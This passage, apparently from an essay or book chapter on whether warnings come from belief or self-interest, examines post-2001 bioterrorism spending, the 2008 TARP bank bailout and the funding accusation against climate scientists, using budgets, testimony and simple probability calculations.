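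Drug companies gained less than one might expect. Congress created BioShield because companies had little reason to develop medicines for attacks that might never happen. It hoped guaranteed money would attract the big manufacturers, but they mostly stayed away, according to Roll Call (2011). The first large contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, went to a small company, VaxGen. Officials cancelled the contract two years later because VaxGen was missing its deadlines.

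The terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, whom Leitenberg quotes with approval, said that bioterrorism "was becoming a cash cow" and that people were "sticking their hands in the pot". Budgets can show the opportunity and gain he describes, but not whether the recipients would have given the same warnings without the money. A government that fears an attack will hire people who already think one is likely, so they end up with the money even if it never changed anyone's mind. The same problem applies to the charge that climate scientists issue warnings to get grants.

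### An adviser on the company's board

Dates can sometimes help to show whether a warning came from belief or from the prospect of gain. Richard Danzig, Clinton's last Navy secretary, joined the board of the biotechnology company Human Genome Sciences in May 2001. Later that year, with his encouragement, the company began testing a possible treatment for anthrax. Willman (2013) reports in *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm*, a Los Angeles Times investigation, that Danzig later led private seminars on bioterrorism for senior officials as a Pentagon consultant. In a 2003 report that the Pentagon paid for, he wrote that terrorists could easily produce anthrax that resisted common antibiotics, and urged the government to stockpile a different type of drug.

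Danzig's company was developing such a drug. The government bought $334 million worth of it, and Danzig received more than $1 million from the company over 11 years. American intelligence agencies never established that anyone had made the weapon he described. Scientists told Willman that making the weapon would be very hard, and Danzig had acknowledged one of the main difficulties in a footnote.

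Philip Russell, a former biodefence official who had attended the seminars, said he had not known about the board seat and called it "a horrible conflict of interest". John Vitko, a senior Homeland Security official, and five others also told Willman they had not known about it, though one former official said Danzig had told him at their first meeting. Danzig disclosed the connection in a footnote to one of the seven papers on bioterrorism that Willman found, and left readers to judge whether it had affected his views.

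Danzig replied that his position posed no conflict. He said he had never lobbied for the drug, had listed the directorship on his confidential government forms, and had given only general policy advice. "I feel that I've acted very properly with regard to this," he said. He added that he would have told officials about anything that might lead them to discount his views. This left Danzig to decide what officials needed to know, and people with an interest may find it hard to see why others would object to it.

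Danzig's general alarm cannot have started with this company. Leitenberg quotes papers from 1997 and 1999 in which Danzig already warned that anthrax could kill hundreds of thousands of people. His narrower warning about resistant strains came after he joined the board, around the time the company started work on its remedy. But it also came after the anthrax letters, and White House adviser Robert Kadlec said he and others had shared the concern. The dates fit sincere belief, motivated reasoning and strategic alarm about equally well.

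The warning helped the company. William Haseltine, its founding president, said the government had "an empty box" where a treatment for resistant anthrax should be, and that his company could fill it. The law required Homeland Security to certify a threat before the government could buy a drug against it. The department certified anthrax in 2004 and added resistant strains in 2006. When Willman asked what the second decision was based on, Vitko called the concern "more forward-looking", meaning that officials were thinking about how the threat might develop.

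### Threats and vulnerabilities

The 2006 certification illustrates the difference between vulnerability and threat assessments, which is central to Leitenberg's critique. A vulnerability assessment estimates how much harm an attack would do, while a threat assessment must also establish whether anyone wants to carry out such an attack and is able to.

Leitenberg says that a threat assessment should examine states' weapons programmes, any spread of materials or expertise from them, any help states have given terrorists, and what terrorist groups have tried to do themselves. By 2009 he found little support for the warnings in any of these areas. The official American estimate of the number of countries with offensive programmes had fallen by about a third from its peak of 13 in 2001. Only about ten former Soviet scientists were known to have moved to countries that worried American officials.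 There was no evidence that any state had helped terrorists obtain biological weapons.

Terrorists had also achieved little on their own. In 1984 followers of the Rajneesh cult sickened more than 750 people in Oregon by contaminating salad bars, but nobody died. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and allied troops overran al-Qaeda's facilities in Afghanistan in December 2001.

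In its first bioterrorism risk assessment, in 2006, Homeland Security multiplied the estimated likelihood of each kind of attack by its projected consequences. The likelihoods came largely from the judgment of dozens of experts. Leitenberg suspected that the intelligence agencies had almost nothing to contribute, because few or no terrorist groups were working on such weapons. If so, officials were treating a vulnerability assessment as a threat assessment. An estimated likelihood that was 100 times too high would make the final risk 100 times too high, even if the casualty estimates were accurate.

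Crisis exercises had a similar weakness. Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise by O'Toole's group and others, simulated a smallpox attack in which each patient infected ten more people, compared with a historical average of three. At the higher rate, one case would lead to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 at the lower rate. Leitenberg argues that such assumptions guaranteed a disaster whatever the players did. He also says that the exercise influenced Vice President Dick Cheney, who then pressed for more spending on biodefence.

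Leitenberg concluded that people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of bioterrorism. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called his work "a much-needed antidote". The Army's war college published it, and one of the college's directors wrote in the foreword that the spending had gone ahead with virtually no threat analysis. The criticism was awkward for an army institute because the military was receiving some of the money.

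His evidence that the exaggeration was systematic is much better than his evidence that it was deliberate. He says that some people admit to exaggerating because they think politicians would not otherwise pay for preparations, but he does not name them in that passage. Anyone who did this was raising a strategic alarm, though perhaps out of real fear of an attack, and others may have fully believed their own warnings.

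Leitenberg also blames the warnings for creating some of the danger. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". If he was telling the truth, warnings that the weapons were easy to make had helped interest al-Qaeda in them. But his message shows that a capable terrorist organisation wanted biological weapons before 2001, which supports part of the warnings.

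### The microbiologists' protest

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter from 758 microbiologists who called the NIH's new focus on biodefence "a misdirection of NIH priorities". The organiser, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, had counted NIH grants before and after the policy changed. Grants on the organisms of most concern to biodefence rose from 33 in 1996–2000 to 497 between 2001 and January 2005, while grants on other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457.

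All the signers had received NIH grants or helped to award them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. They criticised the use of money they were competing for, so their letter was also a warning from interested parties. The official reply came from an interested party too, because NIAID handled about 95% of the NIH's bioterrorism research money.

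NIAID pointed out that Ebright had compared five years with four years and four months. Corrected for this, grants on other disease-causing microbes fell from an average of 125 a year to 105, a drop of about 16% rather than 27%. The institute also said that he had looked at grants from only four review committees, when 30 were reviewing grants in bacterial physiology by 2004. By its own count, NIAID's grants for all work outside biodefence rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then slipped to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. Biodefence therefore seems not to have taken much money from NIAID's other research overall, although some fields may have lost funding.

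Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID, said that the country's leaders had decided to spend this money on biodefence and would otherwise have given it to another department. If so, cancelling an anthrax grant would not have paid for research on tuberculosis. But his argument does not answer the complaint that the leaders had chosen badly. In 2004 the NIH spent $287 million on lung infections and $1.63 billion on biodefence, according to the article *Lung Infection*.

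Some people on each side said things that self-interest does not easily explain. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH staff scientists publicly joined the protest against their employer. Leitenberg quotes Fauci's acknowledgment in February 2005 that pandemic flu was "a greater threat today than bioterrorism". It was an awkward admission from someone whose institute had grown so much because of bioterrorism, though it also studied flu.

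### A suspect inside biodefence

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the person responsible for the anthrax letters. He had worked for 27 years at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, mostly on anthrax. He had killed himself a few days earlier, as prosecutors were preparing charges. No court ever tried the case, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

The Justice Department set out a theory of Ivins's motive in February 2010. Investigators believed that the anthrax vaccine programme to which he had devoted his career was in trouble, and that he expected an attack to revive it. On this theory, unlike the other interested parties in this history, he created the danger himself. The programme did recover after the letters, but it would have done so whoever had sent them.

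In February 2011 a National Academies committee that had reviewed the FBI's laboratory work reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Genetic tests were consistent with a link to a flask Ivins was responsible for but did not prove one. The committee did not judge whether he was guilty, and the FBI said it had never relied on the science alone.

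Who sent the letters matters for judging the warnings. If a government scientist sent them, they show what a trained expert with a good laboratory could do, but are little evidence of al-Qaeda's abilities. According to Leitenberg, O'Toole had quickly concluded that al-Qaeda was responsible and had written a memorandum that circulated among senior officials.

If the attacker was an insider, the response would also look riskier, because the new money greatly increased the number of people who could do the same thing. A government auditor told Congress in 2009 that this growth would inevitably raise the risk of an attack by a laboratory scientist. Screening might not catch such a person. C. J. Peters, a virologist who had known Ivins, told Scientific American that he did not think screening "would have picked up Bruce".

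### The case for spending anyway

Cole, a Rutgers political scientist, reviewed an earlier book by Leitenberg and doubted that the fear was misplaced. The anthrax letters were a real attack, and during the outbreak nobody knew when it would end. About 30,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, which he thinks saved many of them from infection. Cole argues that hundreds of letters could have done far more harm, and that the Rajneesh poisonings show how simple an attack can be. He considered it "largely a matter of perception" whether people had exaggerated the threat.

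Supporters can also argue that a very large harm justifies spending even if it is unlikely. Suppose that $7 billion a year, about the rate of spending in 2009, would halve the deaths in an attack that would otherwise kill 100,000 people. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the spending saves an average of 500 lives a year, at $14 million each. If the chance is 10%, each life saved costs $1.4 million, and if it is 0.1%, each costs $140 million. Judging the argument therefore requires a rough estimate of how likely an attack is, which only a threat assessment can provide.

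The money may also have been worth spending because it helped against natural disease. NIAID reported that its funding for tuberculosis research at outside institutions doubled between 2000 and 2004, and its funding for *Salmonella* research rose by 270%. Biodefence money paid for part of these increases, but the NIH's whole budget was also growing quickly. Leitenberg replies that much of the money had no wider use for public health. Spending directly on common diseases would probably have done more against them, but Congress might never have approved such large sums without the fear of terrorism.

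### The forecast for 2013

In December 2008 a commission created by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. Leitenberg points out that the commission accepted, in the same report, intelligence estimates of "the current rudimentary nature of terrorist capabilities" in biology.

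No such attack happened. In 2013 two Americans separately posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and other public figures, but nobody was hurt. The Syrian government killed many people with nerve gas that August, but that was a chemical attack by a state.

In January 2010 the commissioners gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack, which makes it harder for them to argue that the world had acted decisively enough to prevent one. The prevention paradox is also a weaker defence here than it was for Y2K, because most of the money was not meant to prevent attacks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that less than 2% of federal spending related to biological weapons since 2001 had gone to prevention. Vaccines and drugs save lives after an attack, though Danzig argued that a stockpile might also deter one. Soldiers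 and police probably prevented more, as when troops ended al-Qaeda's project in Afghanistan, but biodefence budgets did not pay for their work.

A forecast of "more likely than not" can be wrong once and still have been reasonable. A 50% chance over five years equals about 13% a year. The table shows the probability of no mass-casualty terrorist attack in the 12 years from 2002 to 2013, if the chance were the same every year.

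| Chance of an attack each year | Chance of 12 years without one |
|---|---|
| 13% | 19% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

The years without an attack count against the commission's forecast but don't disprove it. They provide almost no evidence about whether the true chance was 1% or 0.1% a year. In the earlier calculation, each life saved costs $14 million at 1% and $140 million at 0.1%.

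## Official records and economic estimates: warnings of collapse in the 2008 bailout debate

In September 2008 America's top financial officials warned Congress that the financial system could collapse within days, and asked for $700 billion to prevent it. Congress agreed on 3 October. The system survived, although the recession that had begun in December 2007 became the longest since the 1930s.

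The officials claimed that collapse was near and that only their plan could stop it. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

### How a run can ruin a solvent firm

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. A bank might have $100 billion of assets, funded by $5 billion of its owners' money and $95 billion of debt, of which $30 billion falls due tomorrow. The bank is solvent because it owns more than it owes. Normally it repays the $30 billion by borrowing the same amount again. If lenders refuse, it has to sell assets quickly, which lowers the price it gets.

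If the assets sell for 10% below their proper value, the bank must sell $33.3 billion of them to raise the $30 billion. It loses $3.3 billion and survives. If they sell for 20% below, it must sell $37.5 billion and loses $7.5 billion. That is more than its owners put in, so the bank is insolvent, even though nothing was wrong with its loans the day before. A lender who foresees this has good reason to stop lending before others do, so the fear that a bank will fail can make it fail. The hurried sales also push down the price of similar assets at other banks, which makes their lenders nervous too.

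Lenders also run from banks that have made terrible loans, and outsiders find it hard to tell these banks from sound ones. This mattered in 2008 because a sound bank needs only a temporary loan, while an insolvent one needs someone to absorb its losses.

*Bank lending during the financial crisis of 2008* (Ivashina and Scharfstein, 2010) describes the run on banks that autumn. Investors stopped renewing commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that banks and large companies sell to raise cash, and other lenders demanded more collateral. Companies added to the run by drawing on credit lines that banks had promised them earlier. Dana, a vehicle parts maker, said it wanted the cash at a time of "ambiguity in the capital markets".

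### From Lehman's failure to the law of 3 October

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and a money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its one-dollar shares were worth 97 cents. Savers had considered such funds as safe as bank accounts. They withdrew their money, and the funds, which were major buyers of commercial paper, stopped buying it. Swagel (2009), a senior Treasury economist at the time, writes that this run prompted the Treasury to go to Congress.

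Some executives also raised the alarm in private. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir that the head of General Electric told him on 15 September that the company was struggling to sell commercial paper with maturities longer than overnight. Bank lobbyists and the US Chamber of Commerce publicly urged Congress to act.

On the evening of 18 September, Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, met privately with congressional leaders. People who were there told reporters that Bernanke had said there might be no economy by Monday if Congress did nothing. He was calmer in public, telling a Senate hearing on 23 September that if credit markets did not work, jobs would disappear, more people would lose their homes and the economy would shrink.

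By Monday, Congress had passed no law and no collapse had occurred. But this was not a fair test of Bernanke's warning, because on Friday the Treasury had guaranteed money market funds, using an existing fund that required no vote. The guarantee did show that officials could take some large steps without new legislation.

The Treasury sent Congress a three-page request on 20 September. It would have let the secretary buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets from financial institutions and barred any court from reviewing his decisions.

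The $700 billion figure was not based on an estimate of the banks' losses. A Treasury spokeswoman told *Forbes* that "we just wanted to choose a really large number". Neel Kashkari, the official who went on to run the programme, later gave *The Washington Post* a rough calculation. Americans owed about $11 trillion on homes and $3 trillion on commercial property, and 5% of $14 trillion is $700 billion. He did not explain the choice of 5%. Nobody could value the assets reliably that week, so the guess is not evidence against the danger, but the figure cannot be used to measure it either.

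On 24 September more than 100 economists wrote to congressional leaders, asking Congress not to rush. They accepted that the situation was serious and called for bold action, but objected that the plan subsidised investors who had taken risks, that its terms were unclear and that it could weaken American markets for a generation.

The House of Representatives rejected a revised bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell by almost 9% that day. Supporters took the fall as proof that they were right, but bank shares would have fallen even if no collapse was likely, because investors had been expecting public money for the banks. The Senate passed a much longer version on 1 October. The House followed on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day, creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

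Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would spend up to $250 billion on shares in banks instead of buying their bad assets. Paulson had told senators on 23 September that putting capital into banks was what governments did when banks had failed.

The new plan dealt with a flaw economists had pointed out in the old one. If the government pays $60 for an asset worth $60, the bank has more cash but is no richer. If it pays $80, the bank gains a cushion of $20 against losses, and taxpayers have given away $20. If it buys $20 of new shares instead, the bank gets the same cushion and taxpayers own part of the bank.

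### What the warners stood to gain

Bankers wanted a rescue, which gave them good reason to say that the financial system was in danger. But a bank's chief executive had equally good reason to say that his own bank was fine, since admitting otherwise could start a run. Public reassurances about a single bank were therefore weak evidence of its health. The banks' private borrowing is more revealing. Lending records that Bloomberg News later obtained show that Morgan Stanley owed the Federal Reserve $107 billion on 29 September, the day the House rejected the bailout bill.

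Paulson and Bernanke wanted powers, not money for themselves. After failing to save Lehman and then lending billions to AIG, they also had reason to want Congress to share the responsibility. Congress would take much of the blame if it refused and the system collapsed, while the two men could call the plan a success if Congress agreed and no collapse followed. Managers had faced a similar choice over the Year 2000 problem, when checking everything was safer for their careers than waiting.

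Still, the request was politically difficult. Paulson was asking Republicans, who disliked government intervention, to rescue Wall Street five weeks before an election, and 133 of the 198 House Republicans who voted on 29 September opposed the bailout. It is hard to see why he would have invented the danger, but he could have exaggerated it once he had decided he needed the votes.

Many people suspected Paulson of favoring Goldman Sachs, the investment bank he had run until 2006. Goldman certainly benefited, receiving $10 billion from TARP and another $12.9 billion that AIG owed it and paid with public money. Paulson had sold his Goldman shares, worth roughly $500 million, when he joined the government, so he could no longer profit from a rise in their price. But on 17 September he obtained a waiver from ethics rules that had limited his dealings with the firm.

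His past created a conflict of interest in the Institute of Medicine's sense. It may also have shaped his judgment, since someone who has spent three decades in investment banking might well see the fall of investment banks as the end of the economy. But his past doesn't show that he raised the alarm to help Goldman. Bernanke, a former professor who had never worked there, was just as alarmed. He later told investigators that he and others had thought there was "a real chance" that even Goldman Sachs would fail, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. The Treasury also offered the first nine banks the same basic terms.

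### Had lending really stopped?

The most serious challenge to the alarm at the time was *Facts and Myths about the Financial Crisis of 2008*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis working paper by Chari, Christiano and Kehoe (2008). They agreed that there was a financial crisis but argued that several common claims about its effects were myths. They asked policymakers to say exactly which market had failed and to share hard evidence that their remedy would fix it. The paper appeared on 21 October, too late to affect the vote.

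Three weeks later, four economists at the Boston Fed replied in *Looking Behind the Aggregates* (Cohen-Cole, Duygan-Bump and colleagues, 2008). They accepted that the national totals looked healthy but argued that the totals were misleading.

| Claim | What the totals showed | What Cohen-Cole and colleagues found behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lending had fallen sharply | Total loans were still rising | Companies were drawing on old credit lines, and banks were stuck with loans they would once have sold to investors |
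| Banks had almost stopped lending to one another | Loans between banks had barely changed | The total left out loans to securities dealers, which had fallen, and banks were hoarding cash |
| Companies could hardly sell commercial paper | Top-rated companies were selling about as much as before | Lower-rated companies were in trouble, and more of the paper lasted only a few days |

The first row is the easiest to misread. Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of loans outstanding. Customers repay $50 million, the bank makes no new loans, and a worried company draws $100 million from a credit line the bank agreed to two years ago. Total loans rise to $1,050 million, so lending seems to have grown by 5%, although a new customer could not have borrowed anything.

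Cohen-Cole and colleagues were less successful on other points. They relied partly on anecdotes about lending between banks, and they admitted that simple charts could not show whether banks were refusing to lend or companies had stopped asking for loans. They also conceded that about 80% of business borrowing took place outside banks, though small firms and households had few other sources of credit.

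Ivashina and Scharfstein later had better data, which recorded new loans to large companies separately.

| Quarter | New loans to large US borrowers |
|---|---|
| April–June 2007, the peak | $701.5 billion |
| July–September 2008 | $281.4 billion |
| October–December 2008 | $150.2 billion |

New lending fell by 47% in the last quarter of 2008, although the banks' total business loans had risen by about $100 billion between September and mid-October. Ivashina and Scharfstein traced $26.8 billion of that rise to credit-line withdrawals using news reports alone. The rise in total loans had hidden a real credit squeeze, as the Boston economists said.

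Yet about three-quarters of the fall in lending from its peak had happened before October 2008. Loans for everyday purposes such as working capital and equipment fell by only 14% in the last quarter of 2008. Most of the drop was in loans for takeovers and other restructuring, which companies could more easily postpone.

Companies also borrow less in a recession, so Ivashina and Scharfstein looked for evidence that the run itself had reduced lending. They compared banks that relied on insured deposits, which savers had little reason to withdraw, with banks that relied on short-term debt. A bank with a typical share of deposits made 36% fewer loans in the last months of 2008 than a year earlier. The drop was 49% for a bank with unusually few deposits and 21% for one with unusually many. Weak demand alone would not obviously explain why the banks most exposed to the run cut back the most. Ivashina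 and Scharfstein acknowledge that these banks might have had different customers, but they found the same pattern when they excluded loans for acquisitions.

The evidence does not support everything Bernanke said. The American Prospect quotes him as telling reporters that "corporations aren't able to finance themselves through commercial paper". CNN reported in October that the commercial paper market had shrunk by 11% in three weeks. That was an alarming rate, but most of the market remained, and strong companies were still using it.

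### What officials said once the panic was over

Congress appointed the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) to investigate the causes of the crisis, and the commission held public hearings and interviewed the main officials. Bernanke told it that of about 13 of the most important American financial institutions, 12 had been at risk of failing within a week or two. According to the commission's final report, Timothy Geithner, who had run the New York Fed in 2008, said that none of the biggest banks would have survived if the government had let the crisis run its course.

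These officials had seen private information about the banks, so their judgment deserves weight, but "at risk" is vague. If each of the 12 firms had a one in five chance of failing, we would expect two or three failures. The chance of losing all 12 would be tiny if the firms were independent, but one failure could bring down the next, as in the example of the run. The damage without a rescue would have depended mostly on how strongly the firms were connected. Nobody could measure that well, so we have only estimates of what would have happened.

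The officials also had an interest in telling the commission that the danger had been severe, because that made the rescue look better and its unpopular parts easier to forgive. Bernanke made the remark about the 12 firms in November 2009, while he was waiting for the Senate to vote on his second term. One of the ten commissioners, Keith Hennessey, had been President Bush's senior White House economic adviser during the rescue.

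Within a year, bankers' interest had reversed, and they had reasons to play the danger down. TARP money was unpopular and came with limits on pay, and several banks said they had taken it only because the Treasury insisted.

The testimony about whether Lehman could have been saved settles little, because each of the two witnesses gave the answer that protected him. Bernanke told the commission that the Federal Reserve could not have rescued the firm because Lehman lacked enough collateral for a loan. Lehman's former chief executive had said the day before that regulators could have saved the firm and refused, according to the Associated Press (2010).

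*Bernanke rues Fed's subprime failure* (Barr, 2010) reports that Bernanke also said at that hearing that he regretted not being more candid in September 2008, when he let Congress think that Lehman's failure was partly a choice. He explained that he and Paulson had agreed to be vague because admitting that they were powerless might have frightened the markets. The admission was embarrassing, but it also helped his claim that he could not have saved the firm.

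It also suggests that officials have a motive to understate the danger in public during a financial panic. A central banker who says that most of the big banks are about to fail may cause them to fail. This could explain why Bernanke sounded much more frightened in the closed meeting of 18 September than he did on camera. Or he may have been trying harder to persuade people when nobody could check what he said.

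Evidence besides testimony also supports the claim that collapse was near. Companies were withdrawing cash, banks were secretly borrowing enormous sums from the central bank, and even the sceptics in Minneapolis called the crisis indisputable. Most of this evidence dates from the panic itself, when no one yet had a rescue to defend.

### The power to buy commercial paper

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning Washington think tank, accused Bernanke of misleading Congress about the alternatives to the bailout. Bernanke had warned that companies could not sell commercial paper, and people feared that these companies would soon be unable to pay their staff. In CEPR's *Ben Bernanke's Bad Memory*, Baker complains that Bernanke did not tell Congress that the Federal Reserve could itself buy the paper.

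On 7 October 2008, four days after the bailout law passed, the Federal Reserve announced that it would use emergency powers to set up a fund to buy commercial paper (PBS News Hour, *Fed Aims to Unfreeze Credit Markets With Plan to Buy Short-Term Debt*, 2008). Paulson had reportedly told the president that there was "no Plan B". Baker wrote in The American Prospect that the Federal Reserve had now discovered one, and that the threat of a complete meltdown without the bailout was "nonsense".

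He was more careful in *Will They Get Fooled Again* (Common Dreams, 2010), where he calls it debatable how close the commercial paper market came to freezing but insists that the Federal Reserve could have kept it going on its own. If so, Congress had no reason to hurry and could have demanded better terms from the banks.

This overstates what the new fund could do. It bought only top-rated commercial paper, so it did not directly help the lower-rated companies that Cohen-Cole and colleagues had found to be in the most trouble. It also did not start buying until 27 October. It could not replace the money banks had lost on mortgages, because the Federal Reserve can lend to banks but cannot buy their shares.

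Baker is still right that members of Congress should have known about the power before they voted. Bernanke may not yet have decided to use it, or may have doubted that he legally could, but he could have told them it was under consideration. Lawmakers who believed that payrolls depended on their vote were under more pressure than the facts justified.

### One danger and several remedies

In a real emergency, people compare a plan with doing nothing, which makes almost any plan look good. Suppose that doing nothing would cost $1,000 billion, the Treasury's plan would cost $150 billion, and another plan would work equally well for $100 billion. The Treasury can truthfully say that its plan saves the country $850 billion. The other plan would save $50 billion more, but a warning about the $1,000 billion loss doesn't help anyone choose between the two. Someone who wants a particular remedy can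 therefore use a real danger to win support for it without exaggerating the danger.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission similarly described the choice as one between risking total collapse and injecting trillions of dollars of public money. This leaves out how to inject the money, which the economists had asked about in their letter.

Swagel reveals that in March 2008, six months before Lehman failed, Treasury officials had already written down the options that became TARP. They had considered buying assets, insuring them, putting capital into banks, or greatly expanding federally guaranteed refinancing so that homeowners could keep paying their mortgages. They held back because they thought Congress was unlikely to approve any of these until Paulson and Bernanke could swear that the crisis was "at the doorstep".

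The Treasury is supposed to prepare for crises, although a suspicious reader could think officials had a plan and were waiting for an emergency to use it. Swagel worries that Congress might not listen until it is too late. His account is also useful because it was awkward for his former colleagues. It shows that they had considered capital injections long before Paulson publicly opposed them, and that politics influenced which powers they requested.

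Market data provide little evidence that the plan Congress had actually approved was working. In the week after the law passed, the Dow Jones share index fell by 18%, and banks charged one another record premiums for loans. Conditions began to ease after 14 October, when the Treasury announced the share purchases and another agency guaranteed new bank debt. European governments were rescuing their own banks at the same time, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one measure.

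The Treasury's original plan was clearly not the only remedy, since the Treasury itself replaced it within two weeks. But the banks probably did need public capital, and no official could provide enough of it without a new law. Congress may therefore have been right to pass TARP, though for a reason its main sponsor had rejected.

### Who gained, and what it cost

In *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2008) tried to work out who benefited from the revised plan. They measured how much the largest banks' shares and debt changed in value when the Treasury announced it, after allowing for movements in the wider market. They measured the change in the debt's value using the price of insurance against a bank's default, which falls when investors think the bank has become safer. They estimated the cost to taxpayers by comparing what the government paid with the market value of what it received.

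| Version | Gain to banks' investors | Cost to taxpayers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, December 2008 | $109 billion | $112–135 billion | Loss of $3–26 billion |
| Published article, 2010 | $130 billion | $21–44 billion | Gain of $86–109 billion |

The draft concluded that the plan had created no value in the banking sector. It also found that, of the alternatives it considered for making the banks equally solvent, only Paulson's original plan would have cost taxpayers more. The published article reversed the first conclusion and found a large net benefit. The change came from new calculations about the same events, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either set of numbers. One point in the later version's favour is that its finding went against Zingales's public position. He had attacked the bailout in a September 2008 essay called "Why Paulson Is Wrong".

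In the later work, the biggest winners were the creditors of Citigroup and of three former investment banks, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Taxpayers lost, and so did shareholders in JPMorgan Chase, a stronger bank. These estimates cover only the banks' investors and the government, and leave out whatever the rest of the economy gained from avoiding a collapse, which was the main argument for the rescue.

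The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) cost much less than people had feared. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) at one point expected it to cost as much as $356 billion, but by March 2010 had lowered its estimate to $109 billion, according to HousingWire. The CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) put the cost at $31 billion, and its *Final Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2024) gave about the same figure. The losses came mainly from AIG, the car companies and help for homeowners, while the government made money on its dealings with other financial firms.

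Swagel, a former Treasury official who had worked on TARP, had become the CBO's director in 2019 and so oversaw its estimates of the program's cost. There is no sign that this affected the result. The estimate had settled near $30 billion before he arrived, and the White House budget office reached a similar one.

The Congressional Budget Office notes that the government took on substantial financial risk at the outset of the rescue, and the final cost does not include a charge for that risk. Defenders of the rescue often point out that the banks paid the money back, but a bad investment can still make a profit. For example, if the government puts $250 billion into banks, with an 80% chance of getting back $270 billion and a 20% chance of getting back only $125 billion, it can expect to get back $241 billion on average. That is an expected loss of $9 billion, even though the government will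 probably make a profit of $20 billion.

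## Forecasts scored over decades: climate scientists and the funding accusation

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat near the Earth's surface. Climate scientists have published numerical forecasts of the resulting warming since about 1970, and governments pay for most of their research. Critics say scientists issue these warnings because of the funding. Anyone can compare a forecast from 1975 with the temperatures that followed. The 2008 bank rescue allows no similar check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

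### The accusation

Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has made the charge most fully. In *Climate Science* (2008), he argues that after the Second World War, American scientists thought the public supported them out of gratitude for advances like radar and penicillin. By the end of the 1960s, he thinks, they had come to believe that the support really came from fear, of the Soviet Union or of cancer, and later of environmental harm. Scientists who depend on fear rather than gratitude have a reason to prolong problems instead of solving them. Universities add to the pressure because they take a share of each grant for overheads, and so want more and larger grants.

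Lindzen says that researchers look harder for errors in data that disagree with climate models than in data that agree. His argument doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose a temperature record contains ten honest mistakes, five that hide warming and five that exaggerate it. Researchers who find and fix only the first five will make the warming look too large, even though each correction is right. Lindzen is mostly describing motivated reasoning, and he grants that the system "may not constitute corruption *per se*".

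In a 2007 film on the British television station Channel 4, the climate scientist Roy Spencer said, "Climate scientists need there to be a problem in order to get funding." His colleague John Christy said they had "a vested interest in creating panic".

The critics also say that dissenters suffer. In his 1992 article *Global Warming*, Lindzen wrote that his MIT colleague Reginald Newell lost a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant in the winter of 1989 for analyses that did not show warming. He said reviewers had suggested that the results were dangerous to humanity. According to Physics World's *A climate of alarm*, Lindzen believes many scientists share his doubts but keep quiet to protect their credibility or funding.

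The funding accusation is nearly as old as the public alarm about global warming. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the US Senate in June 1988 that warming had begun. By August 1990, Channel 4 had broadcast *The Greenhouse Conspiracy*, a film alleging that critics of the theory could not get funding. According to Wikipedia's article on the film, Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who appeared in it, preferred to speak of "a coalition of interests" in which scientists needed funds, the media a story and governments a worthy cause.

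In 2025 the accusation became American government policy. That April the Commerce Department ended nearly $4 million in funding for climate research at Princeton University, saying the research promoted "exaggerated and implausible climate threats". President Trump told the United Nations in September that climate change was a "con job". In December his budget director, Russell Vought, announced plans to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, calling it a leading source of "climate alarmism". In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had been the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars.

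The accusers have interests too. Lindzen has held a position at the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, and has advised the CO2 Coalition, which promotes the benefits of carbon dioxide, according to DeSmog's *Richard Lindzen*, a profile on a campaign website. He calls it slander to describe him as a tool of the fossil fuel industry. His affiliations are no better a reason to dismiss his argument than research grants are to dismiss climate scientists' forecasts.

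### What a scientist gains from a grant

A large grant does not make its holder rich. Skeptical Science's *Climate scientists would make more money in other careers* reproduces the budget of a three-year, $437,233 proposal to NASA.

| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay for six investigators | $204,490 |
| Costs of training 135 teachers | $152,679 |
| University overheads | $76,064 |
| Consultants | $4,000 |

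The lead investigator would have received $49,175, or about $16,400 a year. The example is limited because the proposal was for training schoolteachers in climate science and NASA had not yet approved it. But research grants also divide their money among staff, equipment and overheads. Overheads make up 17% of this proposal's total, which gives administrators the interest Lindzen describes.

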